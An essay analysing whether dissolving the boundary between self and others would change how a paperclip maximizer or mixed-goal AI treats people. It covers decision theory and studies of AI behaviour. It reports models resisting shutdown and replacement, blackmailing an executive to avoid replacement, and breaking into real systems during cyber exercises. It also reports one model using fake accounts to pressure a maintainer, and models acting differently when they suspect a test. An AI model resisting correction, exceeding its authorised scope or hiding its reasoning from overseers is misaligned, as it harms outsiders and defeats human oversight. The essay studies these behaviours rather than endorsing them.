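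The philosopher Emad Atiq, in *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, tries to show that such knowledge would also motivate. He draws on Bertrand Russell's idea of *knowledge by acquaintance*, the kind you get by directly experiencing a thing, as opposed to knowing truths about it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suffering consists of a pain together with a felt aversion to that pain.
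2. To know someone's suffering by acquaintance is to experience that very pain and that very aversion.
3. Nothing in how a pain or an aversion feels marks it as belonging to one particular person.
4. So if I were acquainted with your aversion, I would experience it as my own.
5. So I would be averse to your pain.

If this is right, indifference to someone's suffering always involves some ignorance of it. The third step is a modest boundary premise. It's about how pain feels, and it leaves people as separate as we ordinarily take them to be. To support it, Atiq asks us to imagine two subjects who share a brain and feel a single headache, each experiencing it as their own. He also mentions the conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana, whose brains are connected by a band of neural tissue. When something hurts one, both cry. They may be feeling one pain or two similar ones, and we can't tell which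 from their behaviour.

The argument depends on the aversion as well as the pain, because people can feel pain without being averse to it. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Pain for Ethicists* notes many published cases of patients who say they feel pain but don't find it unpleasant. Kahane (2009), in *Pain, dislike and experience*, argues that such cases don't show that pain is bad only because we dislike it, since the badness could still lie in how disliked pain feels. That helps the existence claim, but the cases also show that a mind could feel the sensation without being motivated by it. Atiq's first step excludes these cases by counting the aversion as part of suffering, so it's unsurprising that anyone who fully shares someone's suffering shares the aversion.

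Requiring people to share a motive before they can understand it also seems too strong, because nobody could then understand a paperclip maximizer without wanting paperclips. A defender of the argument can answer that pain is special because its badness is part of the feeling. That may be true, but the argument then again relies on a claim about value rather than on what understanding involves in general.

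Atiq doesn't claim that his argument would reform every agent. He thinks it unlikely that anyone has ever been directly acquainted with another person's suffering, and he regards empathy as only an approximation. Even with full acquaintance, I would have to relieve your suffering only if I wanted to keep my knowledge of it, my aversion to the suffering outweighed my other desires, and I took the necessary means to my ends. A machine that gave this aversion a weight of 30 and the extra paperclips from dismantling a town a weight of 100 would dismantle the town.

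As with Hare's argument, the maximizer may be able to predict what people will do without sharing their feelings. The most accurate predictions might require a model of a person so detailed that the model itself suffered, but its pain needn't affect the part of the maximizer that chooses between plans.

If Atiq is right about what acquaintance would do, the maximizer also has a good reason to avoid it. Suppose it could connect itself to a resident's brain and feel what the resident feels. It would expect this to give it an aversion that competes with making paperclips, so it would refuse for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. It would remain ignorant of something, perhaps knowingly, but it would make more paperclips. Its designers could give it the capacity to suffer before it was able to refuse, but they would then have made something that can be in agony, and they would still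 have to make sure that it cared about the agony of others.

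## What changing the boundary can still alter: self-protection, mixed goals and cooperation

A paperclip maximizer has no self-concern to extend to others, but it still needs some idea of what it is. It has to know which machines will carry out its plans, whether damage to its hardware would mean fewer paperclips, and how other agents will respond to what it does. If it drew the boundary between itself and others differently, it might answer some of these questions differently and so behave differently. Real agents may also have mixed goals. An AI might want paperclips and also care a little about its own welfare, and then the boundary argument would apply to part of what it wants.

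### Protecting oneself as a means

Suppose a paperclip maximizer is going to make 100 more paperclips, and its owners propose to scrap it and build a successor that would make 110. The maximizer agrees because this would produce more paperclips. An egoist that expects 50 more units of welfare would refuse the same proposal, because being scrapped would leave it with none. But if the egoist comes to believe that no deep fact separates it from the successor, and the successor will also have 50 units of welfare, it no longer minds which of them exists.

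The maximizer agrees only if it trusts the successor. Suppose the successor keeps the goal with probability *q* and otherwise makes no paperclips. The maximizer then expects 110*q* paperclips from the swap, which is more than 100 only if *q* is above about 0.91. A maximizer with doubts might therefore resist replacement as hard as an egoist would. To tell them apart, the owners could offer better evidence about the successor and see which one changed its mind.

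Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses experiments that come close to this. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When researchers at Google DeepMind explained to models that a more capable system would replace them, the resistance disappeared. We would expect this from an agent that protects itself only to get a job done, but also from a model that simply follows instructions once they are clear. A model's self-concept may matter too. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, found that models trained to identify with their goal approved replacement by an identical system 95% of the time, compared with 47% for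 the original models.

The boundary premise has no bearing on the maximizer's decision, because it doesn't change how many paperclips the successor will make.

### Could self-protection widen to include us?

Morse's *Superintelligence Alignment Proposal* assumes that competition will favour AIs that try to survive, whatever their developers wanted. It gives two reasons why such an AI might come to count all life as part of itself. First, an AI that plans for the distant future might want a diverse living world around it as insurance against disaster, because smaller and more varied animals carried life forward after an asteroid killed the dinosaurs. Second, an AI can replace its hardware, software and tasks, and only its striving to continue stays the same. It might conclude that this striving is what it really is, and then recognise the same striving in people and animals.

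Morse offers these as intuitions, not proofs, and accepts that narrowly selfish AIs may do better at first. Morse hopes that a superintelligence could see far enough ahead to skip the ruthless stage, and therefore suggests that AI companies train early systems on stories that treat other creatures as part of the AI's own group, and on simulations that span centuries.

The insurance argument doesn't require a wider self. People insure their houses without identifying with the insurance company. If a paperclip maximizer thought the people of a town could repair its factory after a disaster, it would have a reason to keep them alive, but only while they were the best backup available. In the earlier example, dismantling the town yields ten million paperclips and sparing it yields nine million. If a spare factory takes the wire for 200,000 paperclips, the maximizer can build one, dismantle the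 town and still make 9.8 million.

Bostrom gives a general warning that this kind of safety can end suddenly. People might arrange things so that an AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi can calculate the most by promoting human welfare. But if it later expected to get more digits by destroying humanity, its behaviour would change at once.

A companion essay, *Make Superintelligence Loving*, accepts that if we give one AI a sense of self that makes it worse at surviving, another AI without this handicap will outlast it. An AI's sense of self would therefore keep including humanity only if that helped the AI survive. A commenter adds that even an AI with a universal love of life might not keep humans around. If it values the number of living individuals, it could have more of them by favoring insects, and if it values intelligence, it could create more superintelligences instead.

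The argument about striving has a different problem. Recognising something of yours in other people doesn't make you value it in them. A delivery company services its van because it needs the van for deliveries. Convincing the owner that no deep fact separates this van from anyone else's wouldn't make the owner service every van in the city. A paperclip maximizer similarly looks after its own striving because that striving leads to paperclips. Most human striving doesn't lead to paperclips, and some of it uses up wire that the maximizer could have made into them.

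The argument works better for an AI that values its own survival as an end, as humans usually do and as selection might lead AIs to do. Such an AI has a goal that refers to itself, so dissolving the boundary could lead it to want everyone to survive. That would be much better for us than indifference, but an AI that wanted only to keep us in existence could still neglect our welfare, for example by storing us in a vault.

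One commenter on Morse's proposal doubts there would be time for this, because selection between individuals works faster than selection between groups. By the time group selection favoured AIs that protect others, the ruthless ones might already have destroyed us. Morse replies that a superintelligence wouldn't have to wait for selection, since it could see that its long-term survival depends on the group and choose to identify with the group. But this again assumes that its survival depends on the group. Another commenter points out that a bee acts in its own interest without any conscious idea of itself. Selection could similarly produce an AI that is very good at surviving but has no self-conception to widen.

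### Doubts about instrumental convergence

Morse's starting point is instrumental convergence, and some philosophers think people have drawn too much from it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that are easy to run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents will probably pursue power.
- They will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

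Thorstad agrees that money would help him achieve many of his goals. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In his paper on shutdown, he makes the same point about survival. Staying switched on may help an AI achieve one of its goals but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. We can't tell what the AI will do until we know all its goals and how much weight it gives each.

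These points don't make a pure paperclip maximizer any safer, since it has no second goal to restrain it. But they do give us less reason to expect advanced AIs in general to behave like one.

Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They consider every way of shuffling an agent's rewards among different outcomes. Roughly, under most of these shufflings, the best actions keep more options open, and being switched off closes options. Thorstad objects that we can learn little from this about what any actual agent will do. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal, but that doesn't mean he was ever likely to become one.

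He also imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If we count options as the theorem does, most agents would choose to go there. So either telling AIs about Dreamland would make them safe, or counting options is a poor guide to what they would choose.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions an earlier step in Bostrom's argument, the assumption that acquiring vast resources would "promote" almost any goal. This step needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. Sharadin considers two kinds of account from the philosophical literature, one of them based on probability, and argues that neither supports the frightening conclusion.

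Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea. If we know nothing about an agent's final goals, it is more likely to choose a position that offers every option another does and some extra ones. Survival usually fits this description, because a surviving agent can still choose to do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do. But most real choices open some options and close others, so Tarsney thinks the result may not predict much, except for agents that have a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power.

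The offer of a better successor is a choice of this mixed kind. The maximizer can get the 110 paperclips only by letting its owners scrap it and build the successor, so Tarsney's result about survival doesn't imply that it will resist.

If these doubts are correct, fewer AIs will try to preserve themselves by default. That would be good news in general, but it would weaken Morse's proposal, because an AI that doesn't try to preserve itself won't preserve us as part of itself. The objection to the boundary argument would still stand, because a maximizer can dismantle a town for its wire without caring whether it stays switched on.

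### Agents with mixed goals

An agent that wants paperclips and also cares about its own welfare partly satisfies the concern premise. How much the boundary argument changes its behaviour depends on the weights for self-concern (*s*) and paperclips (*c*) in the earlier formula. In that formula's example, Option A yields 100 paperclips, raises the agent's welfare by 10 and lowers other people's by 50, while Option B yields 60 paperclips and changes nobody's welfare.

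With the boundary in place, the agent ignores the harm to others:

A = 10*s* + 100*c*

B = 60*c*

A is better whenever either weight is above zero. With the boundary dissolved, the harm to others counts in full:

A = (10 − 50)*s* + 100*c* = −40*s* + 100*c*

B = 60*c*

Now A is better only if 40*c* is more than 40*s*, which means that *c* has to exceed *s*. Here is how three agents would choose after dissolving the boundary:

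| Self-concern (*s*) | Concern for paperclips (*c*) | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 30 | B |
| 1 | 1 | 60 | 60 | Either |
| 1 | 2 | 160 | 120 | A |

Dissolving the boundary lowers the value of A by 50*s*, where *s* is the agent's self-concern. The reduction is 50 for an agent with a self-concern of 1, 5 for one with a self-concern of 0.1, and zero for a pure paperclip maximizer. The argument therefore changes behaviour more in a selfish agent than in one that cares mostly about something other than itself.

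The boundary may also dissolve only partly, so that the agent counts other people's welfare at a fraction *b* of its own. A strict egoist switches from A to B once *b* passes 0.2, because it then gives the harm of 50 to others more weight than its own gain of 10. An agent that cares half as much about paperclips as about its own welfare doesn't switch until *b* passes 0.6. If it cares more about paperclips than about its welfare, it still chooses A in this example even when *b* is 1.

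The threshold depends on how much harm is at stake, which can greatly strengthen the boundary argument. If Option A lowered other people's welfare by 500 instead of 50, the agent in the last row of the table would switch to B. Once the boundary is gone, even a faint self-concern extends to everybody. An agent that cares a thousand times less about a unit of welfare than about a paperclip would still give up as many as 80 million paperclips to prevent a loss of 10 units for each of eight billion people.

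But it would still go ahead for 80 million and one. Thorstad calls this danger "rapid swamping", in which an agent can achieve so much of some goal that the gain outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. He distinguishes it from "catastrophic underweighting", in which the agent gives that harm far too little weight. A mixed agent with a small *s* could have both problems. Thorstad thinks we need more argument before we expect either in AIs that can learn about morality.

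The formula also assumes that every extra paperclip is worth as much as the last. If the agent cared less about each new paperclip, the welfare term could eventually outweigh the paperclip term. But an agent with a modest goal might keep using resources even after reaching it. Bostrom imagines one that makes the 32 paperclips it wants, then keeps checking that it really has made 32. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent continues if it has no better use for the resources. A mixed agent that had dissolved the boundary would have a better use for them, because it would also value improving others' welfare.

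It would be risky for designers to give an AI some self-concern so that it can later extend this concern to us. In the earlier choice about the successor, with both weights set at 1, a machine that stays has 50 units of welfare and makes 100 paperclips, for a total of 150. If its owners replace it, the successor has 50 units of welfare and makes 110 paperclips. With the boundary dissolved, replacement is worth 160, so the machine agrees. With the boundary in place, the successor's welfare doesn't count and replacement is worth only 110, so the machine refuses. The designers would have made a machine that resists replacement until it accepts a disputed claim about personal identity. If they knew how to give an AI a chosen final goal, they could make it care about people directly.

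### Cooperation without shared goals

Agents with different goals can also have reasons to help each other. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that the dilemma doesn't require selfishness, though textbooks often illustrate it with two selfish criminals.

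He imagines that four billion people have a fatal disease, and the only cure is a substance that humans can obtain by working with a paperclip maximizer from another universe, which wants the substance to make paperclips. If both sides cooperate, two billion people live and the maximizer gets two paperclips. If only the humans defect, three billion live and it gets none. If only the maximizer defects, nobody lives and it gets three. If both defect, one billion live and it gets one. The humans are trying to save lives and the machine feels neither pleasure nor pain, so the dilemma arises because the two sides want different things, not because either is selfish in the ordinary sense.

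Dissolving the boundary would remove the dilemma between two egoists. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post works out that if both players give equal weight to both payoffs, they always agree on which outcomes are better. But the maximizer in Yudkowsky's story isn't trying to increase anyone's welfare, so its dilemma with the humans would remain.

A simpler version has one machine that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples:

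| | Staple-maker cooperates | Staple-maker defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Clip-maker cooperates** | 3 paperclips, 3 staples | 0 paperclips, 4 staples |
| **Clip-maker defects** | 4 paperclips, 0 staples | 1 paperclip, 1 staple |

The machines choose at the same time and never meet again. If the staple-maker cooperates, the clip-maker gets four paperclips by defecting and three by cooperating. If the staple-maker defects, the clip-maker gets one by defecting and none by cooperating. So defecting seems better either way. If the staple-maker reasons the same way, they end up with one each when they could have had three.

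Now suppose the two machines run similar software, so each expects the other to make the same choice as itself with probability *p*. The clip-maker can then calculate how many paperclips to expect from each choice:

Cooperate: 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*

Defect: 1*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 3*p*

Cooperating is better if 3*p* is more than 4 − 3*p*, that is, if *p* is above 2/3. At a *p* of 0.9, the clip-maker expects 2.7 paperclips from cooperating and 1.3 from defecting. The staple-maker's calculation is the same with staples. With the payoffs in Yudkowsky's story, *p* would have to be above 3/4.

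This is *evidential* reasoning, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what the other will do. In *Sanity and Survival*, Hofstadter (1985) observes that the dilemma is virtually identical for any two people in it. If two agents also think about it in the same way, it would be strange for them to reach different answers.

Under *causal* decision theory, by contrast, an agent should consider only what its choice will bring about, and the clip-maker's choice has no effect on the staple-maker's. If the staple-maker will cooperate with some fixed probability *r*, the clip-maker expects 3*r* paperclips from cooperating and 4*r* + (1 − *r*) = 3*r* + 1 from defecting. Defecting is therefore better by one paperclip whatever the value of *r*, even against an exact copy. A causal reasoner can admit that pairs of evidential reasoners usually end up with more paperclips, but say that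 this is because each was lucky enough to face a cooperative opponent.

Some philosophers and AI researchers prefer a third approach, in which the agent asks what would follow from each answer its decision procedure could give. When two machines run the same procedure on the same problem, the answer applies to both, so they should cooperate. This gives a paperclip maximizer a reason to redraw a boundary of sorts, by thinking of itself as choosing for every machine whose decision depends on the same reasoning. But that boundary concerns who is making the decision, and the maximizer can redraw it without caring about the other machine's staples.

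Open individualism doesn't raise *p* by itself. Two machines could belong to one subject of experience but reason so differently that neither's choice is evidence about the other's. They could also run identical software while being as separate as Sidgwick thought people were.

Bostrom notes that an evidential reasoner might go as far as adopting a final goal of helping agents like itself, because this would be evidence that they had done the same for it. He adds that it could get the same result by acting as if it had that goal. An agent that only acted this way might look just as kind as one that had the goal, but it would stop helping once it no longer expected anything in return.

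### Agents with nothing to trade

The clip-maker cooperates because it expects to get more paperclips that way. This works only if the other side can affect how many paperclips the clip-maker gets and if the two sides' choices are connected. Most people facing a superintelligent paperclip maximizer would fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

Suppose the clip-maker is dealing with a village instead of the staple-maker. It gets four paperclips if it takes the village's metal and three if it leaves the villagers enough to live on. Nothing the villagers do can change either number, so the clip-maker does better by taking the metal. This is true however high *p* is, even if the clip-maker is certain that the villagers would make the same choice in its position.

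People might be able to bargain with the machine before they switch it on. Suppose it could then make ten million paperclips if it took everything, or five million if it kept a promise to leave us half. Let *h* be the probability that people switch on a machine that would keep the promise, and *k* the probability that they switch on one that would break it. The expected number of paperclips is 5*h* million if the machine would keep the promise and 10*k* million if it would break it. Keeping the promise therefore gives a higher expected number only if *h* is more than twice *k*.

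So people would have to be good at telling the two kinds of machine apart. If they guess, *h* equals *k* and the promise-breaker can expect twice as many paperclips. They might think a 50% chance of getting half the world's resources is better than letting a rival build something worse, but that reasoning would reward both machines equally. They couldn't rely on what the machine told them, because a promise-breaker would also have reason to sound sincere. A superintelligence might also find a way out without making a promise.

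If people understood the machine well enough to know that it would keep its word years later, when it was far more powerful than they were, they would probably also know enough to build one that cared about them, so they wouldn't need to give half the world to a paperclip maximizer.

A stronger party could bargain on our behalf. If the other machine cared about people instead of staples, it could offer the clip-maker wire in exchange for leaving the village alone, and the villagers would be safe for as long as the deal held. Their safety would depend on that machine's concern for them, which existed before the bargain. The original clip-maker and staple-maker have no such concern, so they could keep every promise to each other and still divide the village's metal equally between them.

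## Whether real AI systems have goals of this kind

The chance that someone will build something like a paperclip maximizer depends on how training and competition shape an AI's goals, and can't be inferred from the orthogonality thesis. There is also some evidence from existing systems, several of which have misbehaved in ways that researchers could study closely.

### What training and competition favour

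Language models learn largely by predicting text that people wrote, and they may pick up human values in the process. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that they learn values and knowledge together. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly produce a word like "wrong", because that is what people write. If you ask it to design an efficient paperclip factory, it won't suggest human flesh as a raw material, even if it has learned a technique that would work. Each step of its plan has to be a plausible continuation of the text before it, so the goal of making paperclips isn't the only thing that determines the steps.

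Heylighen also doubts that a pure maximizer could be very intelligent. A chess player with about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns faces 30⁶⁰ sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, which is too many for any computer to check. The real world offers far more possibilities than chess, so an agent needs values to tell it what is relevant before it starts calculating. A maximizer that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, rust and software bugs, and replacing wood with metal to stop the termites would lead to more rust.

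This is a good reason to think no agent could find the *best* way to make paperclips, but a maximizer doesn't need to find it. Chess programs can't check every sequence of moves either, yet they beat every human player while aiming only to win. A paperclip maximizer could likewise use rules of thumb about what tends to lead to more paperclips.

The argument about training is stronger, at least for current language models. But it doesn't support the boundary argument, because Heylighen thinks these models have no self-interest to extend. Natural selection gave living things a drive to maintain themselves, whereas developers select AI systems for being useful to people. On this view, a model that treats people decently does so because it learned ordinary decency from human writing, and dissolving the boundary between itself and others would add nothing.

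Heylighen may be too quick to rule out self-interest. People write a great deal about wanting to stay alive and get ahead, and a model could learn those attitudes from the same text from which it learned decency. Heylighen makes an exception for AI agents that can copy themselves and vary, since selection could favour the ones that spread best. They might compete with people for electricity. Such agents could satisfy the concern premise, but only by acquiring the drives that make them dangerous.

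*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* relies on competition instead. "Paperclip" is a human-scale concept, so an agent whose understanding of physics keeps changing has to keep working out what the word refers to. Rivals that aim only to become more capable don't have to do this work. The essay also argues that simple drives become broader as intelligence grows. For example, an urge to explore the next valley eventually led people to map the radiation left over from the Big Bang.

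An agent with a crude goal might still eliminate its rivals early, before competition could eliminate it. According to the essay, such an agent would still need intelligence to repair itself, police its descendants and anticipate new threats. But a paperclip maximizer could do all of this in order to make more paperclips. A commenter points out that ants do very well without being clever, and that huge numbers of simple, fast-copying programs might outcompete a few brilliant ones.

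If the essay is right, the winners value intelligence for its own sake. If they want as much intelligence in the world as possible, their goal is world-directed. If each wants to become as intelligent as possible itself, its goal is self-referring, and dissolving the self-other boundary would turn it into a wish for everyone to be as intelligent as possible. Neither goal is about anyone's welfare. An agent that wanted everyone to be as intelligent as possible might want to replace our brains with something faster, whether or not we would enjoy it.

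*The Obliqueness Thesis*, by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, argues that becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values the same. One reason is that agents state their goals in terms of what they think exists, and a more intelligent agent will have different ideas about what exists. Another is that minds may not divide neatly into beliefs that change with learning and values that don't. Taylor rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that building an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself, and the opposite view, that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases.

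Taylor's argument about symmetries comes closest to the boundary argument. People who think hard about a question often notice that two things they had valued differently are relevantly alike, and adjust their values. For instance, someone might believe they will survive only if their atoms do, until they consider that a body with different atoms in the same arrangement would be identical in every other way. In this example, thinking about personal identity changes what a person cares about.

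But that person already cared about surviving. A paperclip maximizer that noticed the same symmetry would conclude that it doesn't matter whether a paperclip keeps its original atoms. Taylor guesses, very roughly, that values and intelligence are almost fully aligned, only "3 degrees off", but admits that it's unclear what this number measures. Even if the guess is right, we still don't know what values intelligent agents would approach, and Taylor says the thesis doesn't imply that they would be morally good.

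### Reckless pursuit of assigned tasks

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' computer systems. Each model was doing a cybersecurity exercise and had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. It did find recklessness, meaning that they kept trying to solve the exercise even when this could hurt someone, and biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

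The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software on a public site and got into a security company's live database. It kept writing that the internet it was using was simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence separately to other copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised evidence as real at only about 1% of its steps.

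Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real, but it carried on in most reruns.

Mythos 5 also caused a separate incident in July 2026, during testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute, a government body, had deliberately given it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt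 caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this incident for the institute in a simulation. They started just before the attack and edited the summary the model used to keep track of its earlier work, to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four edits, when asked, the model usually described an attack as harmful and outside its task. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

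The researchers put eight models through 100 other simulated exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while none of the others exceeded 8%. When Mythos 5 held back, it was mainly because of practical obstacles. Several newer Claude models mostly held back because they judged the attack harmful or outside the task. But they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, so they may behave worse when they don't suspect a test.

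These incidents partly contradict Heylighen's view that a model's learned values keep harmful steps out of its plans. Heylighen accepts that a model might take an unethical step to help a well-meaning user, such as blackmailing the user's boss to save the user's job, but expects better training to prevent obvious cases. A cybersecurity exercise is also unusual because attacking something is a plausible next step in it, so the values a model learned from ordinary text may have less influence there.

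Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5's biased reasoning probably served to complete its assigned task, though they say this is hard to establish. If so, the goal isn't obviously self-interested. It may have been for someone to retrieve the hidden information, which would be world-directed, or for the model to complete *its own* task, which would be self-referring. In the second case, dissolving the boundary between self and other might have some effect, because the goal would then extend to other people's tasks, including the maintainer's work of keeping the project safe. But the goal would be for him to finish that work, and his welfare would matter only if it affected whether he did.

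### Signs of self-protection

The best evidence of self-interest would be a model that protects itself when this doesn't help with its task. The shutdown experiments that Thorstad discusses don't clearly show this, since the models may have resisted in order to finish their maths problems.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* came closer. Researchers gave models control of email at a fictional company, where each model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair. In one version, the researchers removed the conflict over goals by telling the model that its replacement would share its goal. Some models still resorted to blackmail, and some did so more often with this assurance than without it.

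A paperclip maximizer that believed the assurance would have had no reason to do this, so the result is some evidence that those models gave weight to their own continued existence. But the story was contrived, with both a threat and a convenient secret, and a model trained on a lot of fiction might have continued it the way such stories usually go. A model could also try to avoid replacement without having any welfare, meaning that nothing would be good or bad for it.

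The evidence so far therefore includes both kinds of conduct, but the break-ins involved real systems, while the blackmail took place in an invented company. It's hard to say how common either is. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after the cybersecurity incidents and found no other incidents as serious. But it searched for signs of internet access, so it could have missed a model that protected itself without going online.

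### How far behaviour reveals motive

Taylor gives a mathematical reason why the same behaviour can fit different goals, as with the paperclip maker that might have wanted staples. An agent that maximises expected value multiplies how likely it thinks each outcome is by how much it cares about it. We can therefore change its beliefs and values together without changing any of its choices.

As a simplified example of how this applies to Mythos 5, suppose completing the exercise is worth 10 to an agent, and it attacks whenever the harm it expects, weighted by how much it cares, is below 10. It could attack because it thinks its target is probably simulated, even though it cares a lot about not harming real people, or because it knows the target is real but hardly cares.

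| | Chance it gives that the target is real | Weight it gives to the harm | Expected harm | Expected harm once it is sure the target is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken agent | 5% | 100 | 5, so it attacks | 100, so it stops |
| Indifferent agent | 100% | 5 | 5, so it attacks | 5, so it attacks |

Convincing both agents that the target is real separates them, which is roughly what the replays tried to do.

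In the institute's replays, Mythos 5 behaved more like the indifferent agent. Some of Anthropic's reruns are further evidence of this. When the model was about to commit to publishing the harmful software, Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that the internet might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as it had without the added evidence.

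Yet the model behaved as the mistaken agent would when Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet. It never went ahead by the original route, and in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The timing of the information may explain part of the difference. Anthropic also tested a reminder to stay within the exercise. The model stopped at once 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but it stopped only 40% of the time when three turns of its own work followed the reminder. In the institute's replays, the warnings were in a summary of earlier work, and the model then had up to 50 turns to continue. So Mythos 5 may not give harm a fixed weight. Its concern may depend on what it has just read, and a course of action may become harder to stop once it's under way. That would make it unlike a paperclip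 maximizer, which scores a plan the same way however recently it read about the people involved.

Researchers can also read a model's written reasoning or ask it questions, but neither method is fully reliable. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models explicitly considered harm in 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. In the other runs, the models may have considered harm without writing it down, or not considered it at all. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might cause real harm, it acknowledged this 13% of the time. The figure rose to 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read.

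In July, Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and said the models seemed to have attacked because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. Tools that examine a model's internal activity weakly suggested that Mythos 5 was sometimes less sure than it claimed to be, but Anthropic finds those results harder to interpret than written reasoning.

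Even if a model clearly acts to finish its task, researchers would need another test to find out what kind of goal it has. For example, they could tell it that another team had already retrieved the hidden information. A model that only wanted someone to retrieve it would stop, while one that wanted to be the one to retrieve it, or to earn a high score for doing so, might carry on. A boundary argument about welfare also depends on whether success feels good to the model, which researchers couldn't learn from this test.

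## Experiments that change how a model represents itself and others

It is often hard to tell from a model's behaviour what kind of goal it has. Researchers can also change what a model treats as itself and see what happens. Several studies have done something like this, though none was designed to test the boundary argument. Their implications for that argument depend on whether each one changed the model's goals or only what it treats as itself.

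### Telling a model what it is

Hao and Ho, whose replacement results were discussed earlier, changed only what models believed about their identity. They took five open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, and taught separate copies to identify with the model's weights (the file of numbers that training produces), the process now running, all past and future models in the series, the model's goal, or its preferences.

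The training data for each identity consisted of 1,200 short dialogues in which a user asks the model what it is and the model answers in purely declarative statements. A model trained to identify with its weights is told that it is the weights file, that anything running the same file is also it, and that it ends when no copy of the file exists. Another AI checked that no dialogue expressed a wish, an intention, a value judgment or a claim to be conscious, so the training text contained no instruction to protect anything.

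The models then had to approve or refuse a maintainer's proposal to end one of the five things. Hao and Ho report that models refused more often when the proposal would end whatever they identified with. Compared with the untrained models, refusal rates were higher by 45 percentage points for weights, 52 for the running process, 27 for the family, 8 for the goal and 24 for preferences.

These figures don't fit the results that the paper's appendix lists for each model. The untrained models already refused to have their preferences replaced 97% of the time, which leaves no room for a rise of 24 points. Averaging the appendix's results over the five models gives these refusal rates:

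| What the proposal would end | Untrained models | Models that identify with it | Models that identify with something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| Running process | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| Model family | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| Goal | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

The reported rises are close to the gaps between the last two columns, so they may be differences between the trained models. Compared with the untrained models, refusals rose for weights, the running process and the family, but not for goals or preferences. The averages for the untrained models are also uncertain, because one model declined to answer most of these questions and some of its percentages are based on nine replies.

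The table still supports the main finding that models protect what they identify with more than models with a different identity do. The simplest explanation is that the models already had some tendency to protect themselves, perhaps from training on human writing, and learned from the dialogues what "themselves" referred to. If so, the training moved the boundary of the self without changing the goal. But it may have had other effects too, because when Hao and Ho proposed copying an unrelated AI system for no practical benefit, the untrained models never approved, while the trained ones approved between 13% and 29% of the time.

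Whether a model accepted being shut down depended on what it identified with and what would replace it. Models that identified with their weights approved 74% of the time if the replacement was an identical system, but 18% of the time if it was an unrelated one. Models that identified with the running process approved 11% and 5% of the time, respectively, since that process would end either way.

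A paperclip maximizer would accept an identical replacement, as the models that identified with their goal nearly always did. But a maximizer wants its goal achieved, which is different from wanting more systems to have that goal. To help separate the two, Hao and Ho offered to copy the model into a setting that already had a system able to do the work. A paperclip maximizer would gain nothing from this, but the models that identified with their goal approved 43% of the time, compared with 15% for the untrained models. On average, this looks more like a self-referring goal, though the models differed. Approval rose in four of them, from 3% or less to between 22% and 78%, and fell in the fifth from 69% to 3%.

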